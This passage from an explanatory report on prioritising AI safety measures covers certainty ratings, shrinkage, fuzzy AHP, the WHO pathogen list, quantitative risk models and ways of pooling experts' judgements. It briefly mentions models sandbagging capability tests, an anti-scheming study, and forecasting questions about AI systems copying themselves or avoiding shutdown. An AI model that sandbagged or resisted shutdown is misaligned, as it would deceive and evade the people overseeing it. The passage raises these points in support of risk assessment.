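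### Reporting certainty beside the score

Medicine has a well-developed way to keep an estimate separate from the confidence it deserves. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that health-guideline panels use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

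- The studies have a risk of bias.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- The evidence is indirect, because the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- The estimates are imprecise.
- Unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

They can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

The certainty rating doesn't change the estimate, so a treatment can have a large estimated effect with low certainty. For the anti-scheming study, a reviewer's main concern would be indirectness, and a funder might record "large effect on tests, low certainty for real use". This is more informative than lowering the score from 97, because a reader who saw only the lower score couldn't tell whether the effect was small or the evidence was weak.

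A similar separation, between a claim and confidence in that claim, appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare it to weather forecasting in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A forecaster may predict a sunny day and add that, based on past performance, such forecasts are right 95% of the time. They also note that a developer can gain confidence by making a weaker claim, since it is harder to support a claim that a system poses no risk than a claim that the chance of a given loss is below some limit.

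High confidence is hard to reach when a claim has several parts. For a small piece of a safety case with seven components, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component to get 95% overall, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A claim that a measure will reduce risk also depends on several steps. For an audit to reduce risk, for example, auditors must get access, find the flaw and persuade the developer to fix it, so moderate confidence in each step means much lower confidence that the audit will work.

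Someone using GRADE to rank measures still has to decide whether a large, uncertain effect should rank above a small, well-established one. GRADE may also do little to distinguish AI safety measures, since the evidence for most of them would probably be rated low or very low certainty.

### Shrinking thinly supported averages

Shrinkage does change the score. It pulls an average towards a *prior*, which is what the analyst would expect before seeing any ratings, and it pulls hardest when there are few ratings. If a measure has n ratings with average x, and the prior is m, the adjusted score is

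(n × x + k × m) / (n + k)

The constant k is the number of ratings at which the data and the prior count equally. Suppose one measure averages 9 out of 10 from three experts, another averages 8 from forty, and the prior is 6, the score of a typical measure. With k set to 10, the first falls to 6.7 and the second only to 7.6, so the second now ranks higher.

An analyst can estimate k instead of choosing it. In the standard statistical model, k is the variance of individual ratings around a measure's true average, divided by the variance of the true averages across measures. If experts disagree a lot but the measures are about equally good, k is large, and a high average from a few experts is probably due to luck.

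Shrinkage can raise a score as well as lower it, so it is wrong to call it a penalty for weak evidence, as people sometimes do. A measure with an average rating of 3 from three experts, for example, would rise to 5.3. The choice of prior also matters, because an unusual new measure may have little in common with the others on the list. One of the published rankings examined later applies shrinkage to its experts' ratings.

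The formula corrects for small samples, but not for mistakes that many experts share.

### Leaving some belief unassigned

Averages and priors always produce a number, even when an expert wants to say she doesn't know. *Evidential reasoning*, which Jian-Bo Yang and colleagues developed from the 1990s, lets her leave part of her belief unassigned. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which generalises probability so that the beliefs given to specific answers can add up to less than 1.

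Suppose an expert rates audits on risk reduction, with "poor" counting as 0 and "good" as 1. She puts 50% of her belief on "good" and 20% on "poor", and leaves 30% unassigned because she doesn't know how much access auditors will get. Her score lies between 0.5 (if all the unassigned belief goes to "poor") and 0.8 (if it all goes to "good"). An expert who was sure that audits were middling would give a single score of 0.65, the midpoint of that range.

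To combine criteria, the analyst first multiplies each belief by its criterion's weight and leaves the rest uncommitted. The straight-line cost score of 67 for audits translates into two-thirds good and one-third poor. With equal weights of 0.5, the beliefs become:

| Audits (invented) | Good | Poor | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| Cost | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

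The combined belief in good adds up the cases in which both criteria point to good, or one does and the other is uncommitted:

0.250 × 0.333 + 0.250 × 0.500 + 0.650 × 0.333 = 0.425

The analyst does the same for the grade "poor", discards the cases in which the criteria contradict each other, removes the share left unassigned only because of the weights, and rescales the rest to total 100%. The result is 63% good, 26% poor and 11% unassigned, which gives a total between 0.63 and 0.74. A weighted sum of the two ranges gives a similar result, from 0.58 to 0.73. Evidential reasoning gives a somewhat higher total because it strengthens a grade that both criteria support, but a funder would find the weighted sum far easier to check.

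Discarding contradictions can produce badly wrong conclusions when sources conflict strongly. Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining one patient. The first is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while the second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's original rule discards every conflicting combination and so gives a tumour 100%. Weighting the sources first reduces this effect, but an analyst should still check how much conflict the calculation has discarded.

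### Intervals and fuzzy numbers

Experts can also express doubt by giving ranges for their comparisons. If expert 1 answers "1 to 3" for audits over interpretability research, "2 to 4" for interpretability research over incident reporting, and "3 to 5" for audits over incident reporting, the row geometric mean gives these limits:

| Expert 1 (invented), risk reduction | Lowest priority | Original priority | Highest priority |
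|---|---|---|---|
| A: audits | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| B: interpretability research | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| C: incident reporting | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Incident reporting ranks last for any answers within those ranges. Interpretability research can rank above audits only if all three answers are near the ends least favourable to audits. The funder can therefore be more confident about which measure ranks last than about which ranks first.

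A *fuzzy* number gives each value in the range a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Saaty and Tran describe a judgement whose most plausible value is 8 and whose limits are 6 and 9. Membership rises in a straight line from 0 at 6 to 1 at 8, then falls to 0 at 9, so 7 has a membership of 0.5. Researchers have used fuzzy numbers in the AHP in hundreds of studies, hoping to handle uncertainty better.

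Saaty and Tran think this is a mistake. In their view, judgements on the 1 to 9 scale are already fuzzy, because an unsure expert can choose an intermediate value, and no theorem shows that making them fuzzier brings priorities closer to the truth. They tested this with three problems that have known answers: US drink consumption, the protein in seven foods, and the areas of five shapes. A fuzzy procedure replaced the original answers with others from ranges around them. Adding up the gaps between the estimated and true shares gives the following errors:

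| Exercise | Error with original answers | Error after fuzzy procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 4 percentage points | 10 |
| Protein | 10 | 17 |
| Shapes | 17 | 18 and 24 (two runs) |

The fuzzy results were worse every time, although the answers had become more consistent.

Their examples count against using fuzzy numbers to improve a single best estimate. They are much weaker evidence against using ranges to show how far the ranking could move, because the tested procedure ends by picking one set of answers. Some of the ranges are also odd. In the first run on the shapes, the ratio of the circle to the square could be anything from 0.001 to 1.167. The true ratio, about 2, lies outside that range, and it's hard to believe that anyone looking at two shapes of similar size thought the square might be a thousand times bigger than the circle.

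It makes sense to ask experts for their own ranges and to report the results as ranges. An analyst who instead adds one point either side of every answer afterwards learns nothing about the experts' uncertainty. Plain intervals are enough for most funders, since few experts could explain why their membership curve should be a triangle.

### Should well-evidenced measures come first?

Many funders feel that a measure with good evidence should rank above one without, and there is a sound statistical reason for this. Suppose twenty measures are equally good, and one expert scores each with random error. The highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, because the analyst picked it for being the highest. A ranking that ignores the quality of evidence therefore tends to put lucky or overconfident guesses at the top. It also favors experts who sound sure, since "cuts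 the risk by 80%" beats "somewhere between 10% and 60%" if the analyst records only a best guess.

But giving points for good evidence creates a different bias. Developers can test a new training method on benchmarks within days. Nobody can run a trial of an international treaty, and a scheme to protect whistleblowers might take ten years to show results. If evidence quality is a criterion, training methods gain points over treaties because they are easier to test, even though ease of testing has nothing to do with how much harm a measure prevents. The bias then grows, because funders give money to measures that have evidence, and some of that money pays for more evidence.

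Suppose one measure is known to cut a certain risk by 10%, while another has an even chance of cutting it by 30% or doing nothing. The second cuts the risk by 15% on average, so a funder who deducts points for uncertainty and picks the first should expect to prevent a third less harm. Uncertainty could justify the cautious choice if the second measure might do damage or be hard to reverse, but the funder can score those concerns separately and openly.

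It is better to correct an estimate for the quality of its evidence than to give evidence quality its own weight in the score. An optimistic guess backed by weak evidence should shrink towards what similar measures have achieved. Deducting points for weak evidence as well would count the same weakness twice. The certainty rating can stay beside the score so the funder can see which estimates are most likely to change.

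### The WHO's bacterial priority list

The World Health Organization (WHO) has put data and expert opinion on one scale twice, in 2017 and 2024, to rank bacteria that resist antibiotics. WHO (2024) addresses the list to drug developers, research funders and policymakers. Sati, Carrara and colleagues (2025) describe the second round in *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024*. An advisory group of 23 experts, chosen from 120 applicants, helped select 24 types of resistant bacteria and rate each on eight criteria:

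| Criterion | Basis of the rating | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Share of infected patients who die | Literature reviews |
| Incidence | Cases per million people | Global disease-burden data |
| Non-fatal burden | Years lived with disability per million people | Global disease-burden data |
| Resistance trend | Number of WHO regions where resistance is rising | 23 surveillance systems |
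| Transmissibility | Spread among people, animals, food and the environment | Literature reviews |
| Preventability | Points for effective hygiene, vaccines and other prevention | Treatment and prevention guidelines |
| Treatability | Points for available, safe and affordable drugs | Treatment and prevention guidelines |
| Drug pipeline | New antibiotics approved or in trials | WHO's pipeline analysis |

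The first four criteria are quantitative. The team estimated them with statistical models and sorted the estimates into levels. For example, mortality above 30% counts as high, and 21% to 30% as medium-high. Levels make different kinds of data comparable, but they discard detail. Infections that kill 31% of patients get the same rating as infections that kill 60%.

For the other four, the team started from published evidence, and the advisory group settled the ratings by discussion and consensus, using its own judgement to fill major gaps. Point systems limited the role of opinion. Treatability, for example, gains a point if patients can take the drug by mouth and loses one if the drug is expensive. Because these points depend on facts, anyone can check them, unlike a direct expert rating from 1 to 5. A panel on AI safety could score audits similarly, giving points for access to the model's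 internal workings or for publishing the findings.

The weights came from a separate survey of 100 experts, including the advisory group, using a method called PAPRIKA. In each question, an expert saw two imaginary bacteria that differed on two criteria, for example one that was deadlier and one that was harder to treat, and chose which deserved priority. Software skipped any question whose answer followed from earlier ones. Experts never had to say how much more priority one deserved, so the method avoids the dispute about whether "strongly" means five. The experts who took part answered a median of 43 questions.

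Sati and colleagues averaged the weights from 79 responses. Treatability got 21% of the total weight and mortality 16%. Together with the resistance trend, they made up 48%. The researchers then used the weights to give each pathogen a total score between 0% and 100%. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, came first with 84%, and penicillin-resistant group B streptococci came last with 28%.

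WHO publishes three tiers: critical for the top quarter of scores, high for the middle half and medium for the bottom quarter. Tiers avoid emphasizing tiny differences, such as the one-point gap between *Shigella* (70%) and resistant *Enterococcus faecium* (69%). But the cutoffs depend on which bacteria are listed, so removing a few low-scoring ones could push others down a tier without any change in how dangerous they are. The team also grouped related bacteria and gave each group its highest member's rank. Carbapenem-resistant members of one order ranked first, fifth and twelfth, and all are listed as critical, although the twelfth would have been only high priority on its own.

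The stability checks are thorough for the weights. The survey repeated two questions, and 63% of the experts gave the same answer again to both, 23% to only one and 14% to neither. About 75% of the repeated answers therefore matched, compared with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options. Individual answers were quite noisy, but excluding the experts who matched on neither question made no significant difference to the ranking. Experts from poorer countries gave treatability less weight (17%) and incidence more (14% instead of 11%), but the ranking again held.

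All these checks vary the experts but use the same table of ratings. Sati and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.9 between experts' rankings, but a pathogen that rates badly on most criteria will rank near the top for almost any expert, whether or not the ratings are right. If the levels of treatability are evenly spaced, moving *Enterococcus faecium* up one level would add about five points to its total, enough to pass both *Shigella* and drug-resistant typhoid at 71%. Varying the uncertain ratings would have been a more demanding test than varying the experts.

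Sati and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance is weak in some regions, which affects those ratings for mortality, incidence and resistance trends. The rule for trends gives the highest level to bacteria whose resistance is rising in at least three WHO regions "or in most regions with data", so regions without data don't count. Mukhopadhyay, Peng and Tun (2025), in a commentary also called *The 2024 WHO bacterial priority pathogens list*, argue that relying on surveillance from rich countries may understate the burden in poorer ones. They also object that the criteria centre on human health and leave out farming and the environment, where much resistance develops. A survey about weights can't reveal such an omission, because it covers only the criteria already on the list.

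AI safety has much less data to work with. WHO could start from deaths, cases and laboratory results for every pathogen, and its experts filled the gaps. For most AI safety measures, experts would have to supply nearly all the values.

### Estimating effects in natural units

The alternative to scoring measures from 0 to 100 is to estimate the harm they prevent in dollars or deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, sets out one way to do this. Its authors developed it on cyberattacks, where they measure harm in dollars. For each kind of attack, the yearly damage is

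number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $32 million, an increase of $22 million. A safeguard that brought the success rate back to 5% would save $12 million a year. These figures are invented, but a funder could compare a real estimate of this kind directly with the safeguard's cost, which a priority of 0.56 doesn't allow.

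The method has six steps. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into parameters like those above, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, mostly benchmarks, and ask experts how each level of capability would change each parameter. For instance, if a certain coding task were the hardest a model could solve, how likely would a criminal group with access to that model be to develop a given type of malware? A benchmark result doesn't measure risk directly, which is the problem the anti-scheming study raised, so an expert has to state the link between the two as a number that others can dispute.

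In the last step, a computer draws a plausible value for every parameter, calculates the damage and repeats the process many times. The result is a range of outcomes with probabilities, such as a 90% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout. Working with whole ranges also matters for the average. For quantities such as damage, the method uses a distribution with mean

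(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million, twice the best guess.

The model can also show how measures interact, which a weighted sum can't. Suppose attackers have two independent ways into a system and each works half the time. At least one works 75% of the time. Blocking either one reduces this to 50%, and blocking both reduces it to zero. The second safeguard therefore reduces the attackers' chance of success by twice as much as the first, even though the two are identical, so an expert can't give either one a fixed score in isolation.

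People can also notice when an estimate in natural units is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, its builders know they have something to fix. To test a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing its estimates, the SaferAI team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with unusually good data.

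The method is slow and incomplete. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The team excludes diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market, and admits that its ranges probably understate the total risk when a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. The parameters are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because more criminals will attempt an attack that usually works. If models deliberately underperform on capability tests (*sandbagging*), every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

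Using natural units also leaves questions of value open. If one model estimates the harm from cyberattacks in dollars and another estimates the harm from biological attacks in deaths, their results can't go on one list until someone decides how many dollars a death is worth.

A funder could still combine the two approaches by using a modelled measure as an anchor for the others. Suppose a risk model estimated that interpretability research would prevent $3 million of damage. Expert 1's comparisons imply that audits reduce risk 1.75 times as much, so audits would prevent about $5.3 million. This estimate inherits the errors of both the model and the expert, and it assumes that the model measures the same risk the expert had in mind. But it is testable, because later evidence could contradict it.

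## Pooling experts who disagree

Most of the calculations so far have used only expert 1's answers. The funder in the invented example must make one decision using both expert 1's answers and those of expert 2, who holds the opposite view just as strongly. *Pooling* means combining several experts' judgements into one set of numbers or one ranking.

### Averaging answers or averaging priorities

An analyst can pool the experts' answers and calculate priorities from the merged grid, or calculate each expert's priorities first and pool those.

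The experts' answers are ratios, so an ordinary average of them can change the ranking depending on which way the questions were asked. Expert 1 prefers A to B by a factor of 2 and expert 2 by a factor of 1/2. These average 1.25, so together they seem to favour audits. If they had been asked about B compared with A, their answers would have been 1/2 and 2, which also average 1.25 but seem to favour interpretability research. Averaging the answers to all three comparisons in the direction they were asked ranks A first with a priority of 0.441 and C last with 0.209. Averaging the reversed answers ranks C first with 0.483 and A last with 0.229.

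The geometric mean gives the same result in both directions. For two experts it is the square root of the product of their answers, and for n experts the nth root. If the answers are a and b, then

√(1/a × 1/b) = 1/√(a × b)

When experts' answers are pooled with the geometric mean, the pooled preference for B over A is the reciprocal of the pooled preference for A over B, as the AHP requires. János Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that, for equally weighted experts whose answers each contribute separately, only the geometric mean has this property and two others. The second property is that if all the experts give the same answer, the pooled answer equals it, and the third is that if they all double their answers, the pooled answer doubles.

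Pooling the priorities raises the same choice between averages:

| Risk reduction (invented) | A: audits | B: interpretability research | C: incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.558 | 0.320 | 0.122 |
| Expert 2 | 0.137 | 0.238 | 0.625 |
| Ordinary average of the priorities | 0.347 | 0.279 | 0.373 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The ordinary average puts incident reporting first even though the experts' answers are exact opposites, because expert 2 gives their favourite a bigger share than expert 1 gives theirs. The geometric mean gives a three-way tie. If the analyst uses the row geometric mean to calculate priorities, pooling the answers and pooling the priorities always give the same result, since both multiply the same numbers and take the same roots. If the analyst uses the eigenvector instead, the results can differ when there are four or more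 items.

Ernest Forman and Kirti Peniwati argued in 1998 that analysts should pool experts' answers when the group acts as a single body, and pool their priorities when members act as separate individuals. Calculating each expert's priorities is useful in either case, because the grid of pooled answers doesn't show who disagreed with whom.

### A view that neither expert holds

Every entry in the pooled grid is 1. The grid's consistency ratio is zero, better than either expert's 0.016, because the two experts' contradictions are in opposite directions and pooling cancels them. An analyst who checked only the pooled ratio would think the judgements were excellent.

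When the funder adds cost, the order depends on cost alone, because all three measures tie on risk reduction. Incident reporting comes first at any cost weight above zero, followed by audits and then interpretability research. With a cost weight of 10%, for example, the pooled totals are 0.357, 0.329 and 0.314.

A funder who chose that weight cares almost entirely about risk reduction, yet the pooled ranking depends only on cost. With the same weight, audits score far above incident reporting on expert 1's answers (0.531 to 0.167) and far below it on expert 2's (0.151 to 0.620). Both experts think the choice matters a great deal for safety, but after pooling, the choice appears to make no difference to safety.

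Choosing the cheapest measure may still be sensible if the funder can't tell which expert is right. But the reason would be ignorance, which research can reduce. If the measures really were equally effective, paying to find out more would be pointless. Equal priorities could come from experts who see no difference, experts who have no idea, or confident experts who contradict each other. To tell such cases apart, CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and that it won't. Two experts who know nothing would report weak evidence on both sides, while confident opponents would each report strong evidence on a different side.

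### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 as proof that no fair way of pooling exists. Arrow considered rules that turn individual orders of preference, whatever they are, into one group order. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
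- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking when experts disagree. Suppose three experts rank the measures A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The theorem applies to rules that use only the order of preferences, whereas graded comparisons also show how strong the preferences are. Suppose the first of those three experts scores A, B and C in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, while the other two think their first choice is twice as good as their second and four times as good as their third. Multiplying the scores gives 18 for A, 12 for B and 8 for C, so the circle disappears. When every expert is perfectly consistent, the geometric mean satisfies versions of all three conditions that use ratios instead of orders. When an expert's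 own answers contradict each other, the second condition can fail, because that expert's comparisons with C affect the calculated ratio of A to B.

This escape from Arrow's theorem works only if a given number means the same strength of preference for everyone. Suppose two experts prefer A to B by a factor of 2 and a third prefers B to A by a factor of 9. The pooled ratio of A to B is 0.76, so B wins against the majority. But if the third expert says 9 where the others would say 3, converting that 9 to a 3 raises the pooled ratio to 1.10, and A wins. As the evidence on verbal scales showed, people attach very different numbers to the same words. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when people report strengths of preference on interval scales that can't be compared between individuals. Experts who know how the pooling works also have a reason to exaggerate.

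Arrow's conditions describe a fair way to combine preferences. For a factual question, such as how many dangerous flaws auditors would catch, the aim is to get the right answer. Letting one expert decide is fine if she is the one who knows, but it is hard to tell which expert that is.

### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is meant to reduce disagreement before pooling. A coordinator questions the experts separately, shows everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and lets them revise, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to the most senior expert. The written reasons can also show that experts understood a question differently. If expert 1 assumed that auditors would have full access to a model and expert 2 assumed they would see only its outputs, the analyst could split audits into two measures and ask again.

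In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are only modest evidence about specialists judging rare disasters. Agreement after several rounds is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may move towards the majority view just because it is the majority view.

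Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, then saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments before revising. The risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The panel thought AI users and the general public were most vulnerable, and that governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for addressing the risks.

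For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts agreed most at the extremes. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the rule. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the experts must have answered 5, so the 60% requirement is already nearly met. The median can be 3 even if far fewer than half answered 3.

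The researchers also considered why experts disagreed:

| What experts rated | Main kind of disagreement | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is vulnerable | Factual: who is exposed to which risks | Better evidence |
| Who is responsible | Normative: how much blame belongs to distant causes | A decision about values or law |
| How severe the harm will be | How likely the catastrophic outcomes are | Hard to say, since many of these risks have no base rate |

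Averaging the ratings in the first row could give a good estimate of a fact, while averaging those in the second row is closer to taking a vote.

Each expert rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. This keeps out uninformed answers, but the severity ranking then compares averages from different groups, and a risk could rank high because its specialists tend to worry more than other experts. When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their three biggest concerns, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it was 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their expertise because those came easily to mind, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about.

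Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts about the effectiveness, cost or feasibility of individual measures, so their study can't rank them. Even the estimates for "pragmatic mitigations" as a package are hard to interpret. The description was deliberately brief, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, in which case the average combines answers to different questions. They suggest a separate Delphi study of the mitigations themselves. A later section examines a few existing surveys that rate measures.

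### When discussion doesn't bring agreement

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one from April and May 2023. Eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI worked with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

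Over the project, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The groups differed less over longer periods and a wider range of harms. The median forecast of a severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mainly about when and how things would go wrong. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that extinctions often followed the arrival of a more intelligent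 species. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

The choice of formula can greatly change a pooled forecast. The ordinary average of the two final forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while their geometric mean is about 1.5%. A funder who used the average would treat AI catastrophe as more than six times as likely as a funder who used the geometric mean, even if both had the same evidence.

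These forecasts are more than three years old, and the participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The institute has since started a panel that surveys experts repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the spread of experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty. In a later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Repeating such questions could show whether the groups' forecasts move closer together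 as evidence arrives.

### Weighting experts by their record

If discussion fails, an analyst could give more weight to experts whose past judgements were accurate. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, set out in 1991, does this with test questions. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

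The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and information. *Calibration* measures how well her stated probabilities match the results. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect one answer below her lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above her highest value. If eight answers fall outside her limits instead of two, she is overconfident. *Information* measures how narrow her ranges are, so that she can't score well just by giving very wide ones. Her weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration is too poor.

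In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using most of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that combined accuracy and narrowness. This is good evidence for the method where suitable test questions exist.

Questions that test experts' forecasting skill are hard to find for long-run AI risk. The answer must be known soon, and skill at answering the question must carry over to the one the funder cares about. Nobody can check the second requirement directly until the long-run outcome is known. A related, more manageable problem is finding early events that would change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters to find such events, and wrote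 75 forecasting questions from the results. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100.

The researchers measured how informative each question was as a percentage of the value of knowing whether extinction will happen. The best question for 2030, which scored 3.55%, asked whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of the popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but they still left almost all of the uncertainty. The adversarial collaboration had a similar result. One of its best questions for 2030 was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in an AI system,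 such as copying itself or avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Weights based on that result would count both groups equally and would not resolve their disagreement. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters did so by more. Weights based on AI progress alone would therefore favour the domain experts. But predicting how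 fast models improve is a different skill from predicting whether they will cause a catastrophe, or whether an audit would prevent one.

Performance weighting may be more useful for the nearer steps in an argument. A funder could ask experts to estimate how often auditors find flaws planted in a model, then weight their opinions about audits by how accurate those estimates were.

### When experts apply different standards

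Experts with similar training can also disagree because they judge by different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They practised with the same rating guide for 90 minutes, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including possible harm, empathy and whether the answer was clear about the AI's limits.

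Their agreement was poor. On a standard measure of reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement, single ratings scored between 0.087 and 0.295 depending on the factor. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes can be fatal. Their figures broadly support this, although answers that might reinforce hallucinations came marginally higher:

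| Type of risk in the answer | Average distance from the three raters' mean, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforces hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supports suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supports self-harm | 0.566 |
| Punishes ADHD behaviours (lowest) | 0.461 |

The differences between topics are small, and an average distance of about half a point doesn't suggest deep conflict. Reliability scores also fall when the answers are of similar quality, because raters have less real difference to detect. The ratings for one factor, the AI's clarity about its limits, are more worrying. Of the answers the first psychiatrist rated 4 on this factor, the third rated 96% a 2. In interviews, the third said she gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The first accepted an answer that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average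 of 3 would match neither standard, and hiring more psychiatrists would only show how common each standard is.

Jafari and colleagues also argue that the third psychiatrist was consistently strict because she rated the potential for harm highest, at over 4.7. This is doubtful, because they describe the scale in two incompatible ways. In their methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, so her rating would mean she thought the answers were nearly harmless. In their results section, a higher score means more harm.

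Graded comparisons would remove one source of such disagreement. An expert who is harsh about everything will give any two measures low ratings, but her harshness cancels out when she compares them. Comparisons don't help when experts disagree about what makes a measure good, as the psychiatrists did about the AI's limits.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts are expensive and busy, so some analysts ask language models to play them. Svoboda and Lande (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, ran an entire AHP this way to decide how to protect a company's data centre from social engineering, in which attackers trick staff into giving them access. One version of GPT-4 recommended a panel of five to seven experts. The researchers chose seven, and the model wrote descriptions of them, such as a cybersecurity strategist called Dr Ava Chen who is "detail-oriented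 and analytical". The researchers set up a separate version of GPT-4 to play each character. The characters proposed criteria and options, voted on which to keep, and made all the pairwise comparisons, which the researchers pooled with the geometric mean.

Staff training ranked first with a score of 0.277, ahead of intrusion detection at 0.224. Svoboda and Lande estimate that the exercise cost $4, compared with $700 for seven human experts. They take the low consistency ratios, mostly under 0.01, as a sign of reliability, and note that the top-ranked measure matches general expert opinion. But they had no human panel for comparison, and GPT-4 may have learned that opinion from its training text, so the match may not be independent support.

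Oddly, the characters gave a weight of 0.264 to service level agreements, which are contracts about matters such as response times, and only 0.120 to awareness of social engineering, the threat they were supposed to address. Svoboda and Lande say that an ordinary average of the answers should give a similar result to the geometric mean. That is roughly true when the experts nearly agree, but with the invented experts the ordinary average could put either audits or incident reporting first.

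The larger problem is independence. Pooling improves accuracy because experts' errors partly cancel, and shared errors don't. If the errors of n equally good experts have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

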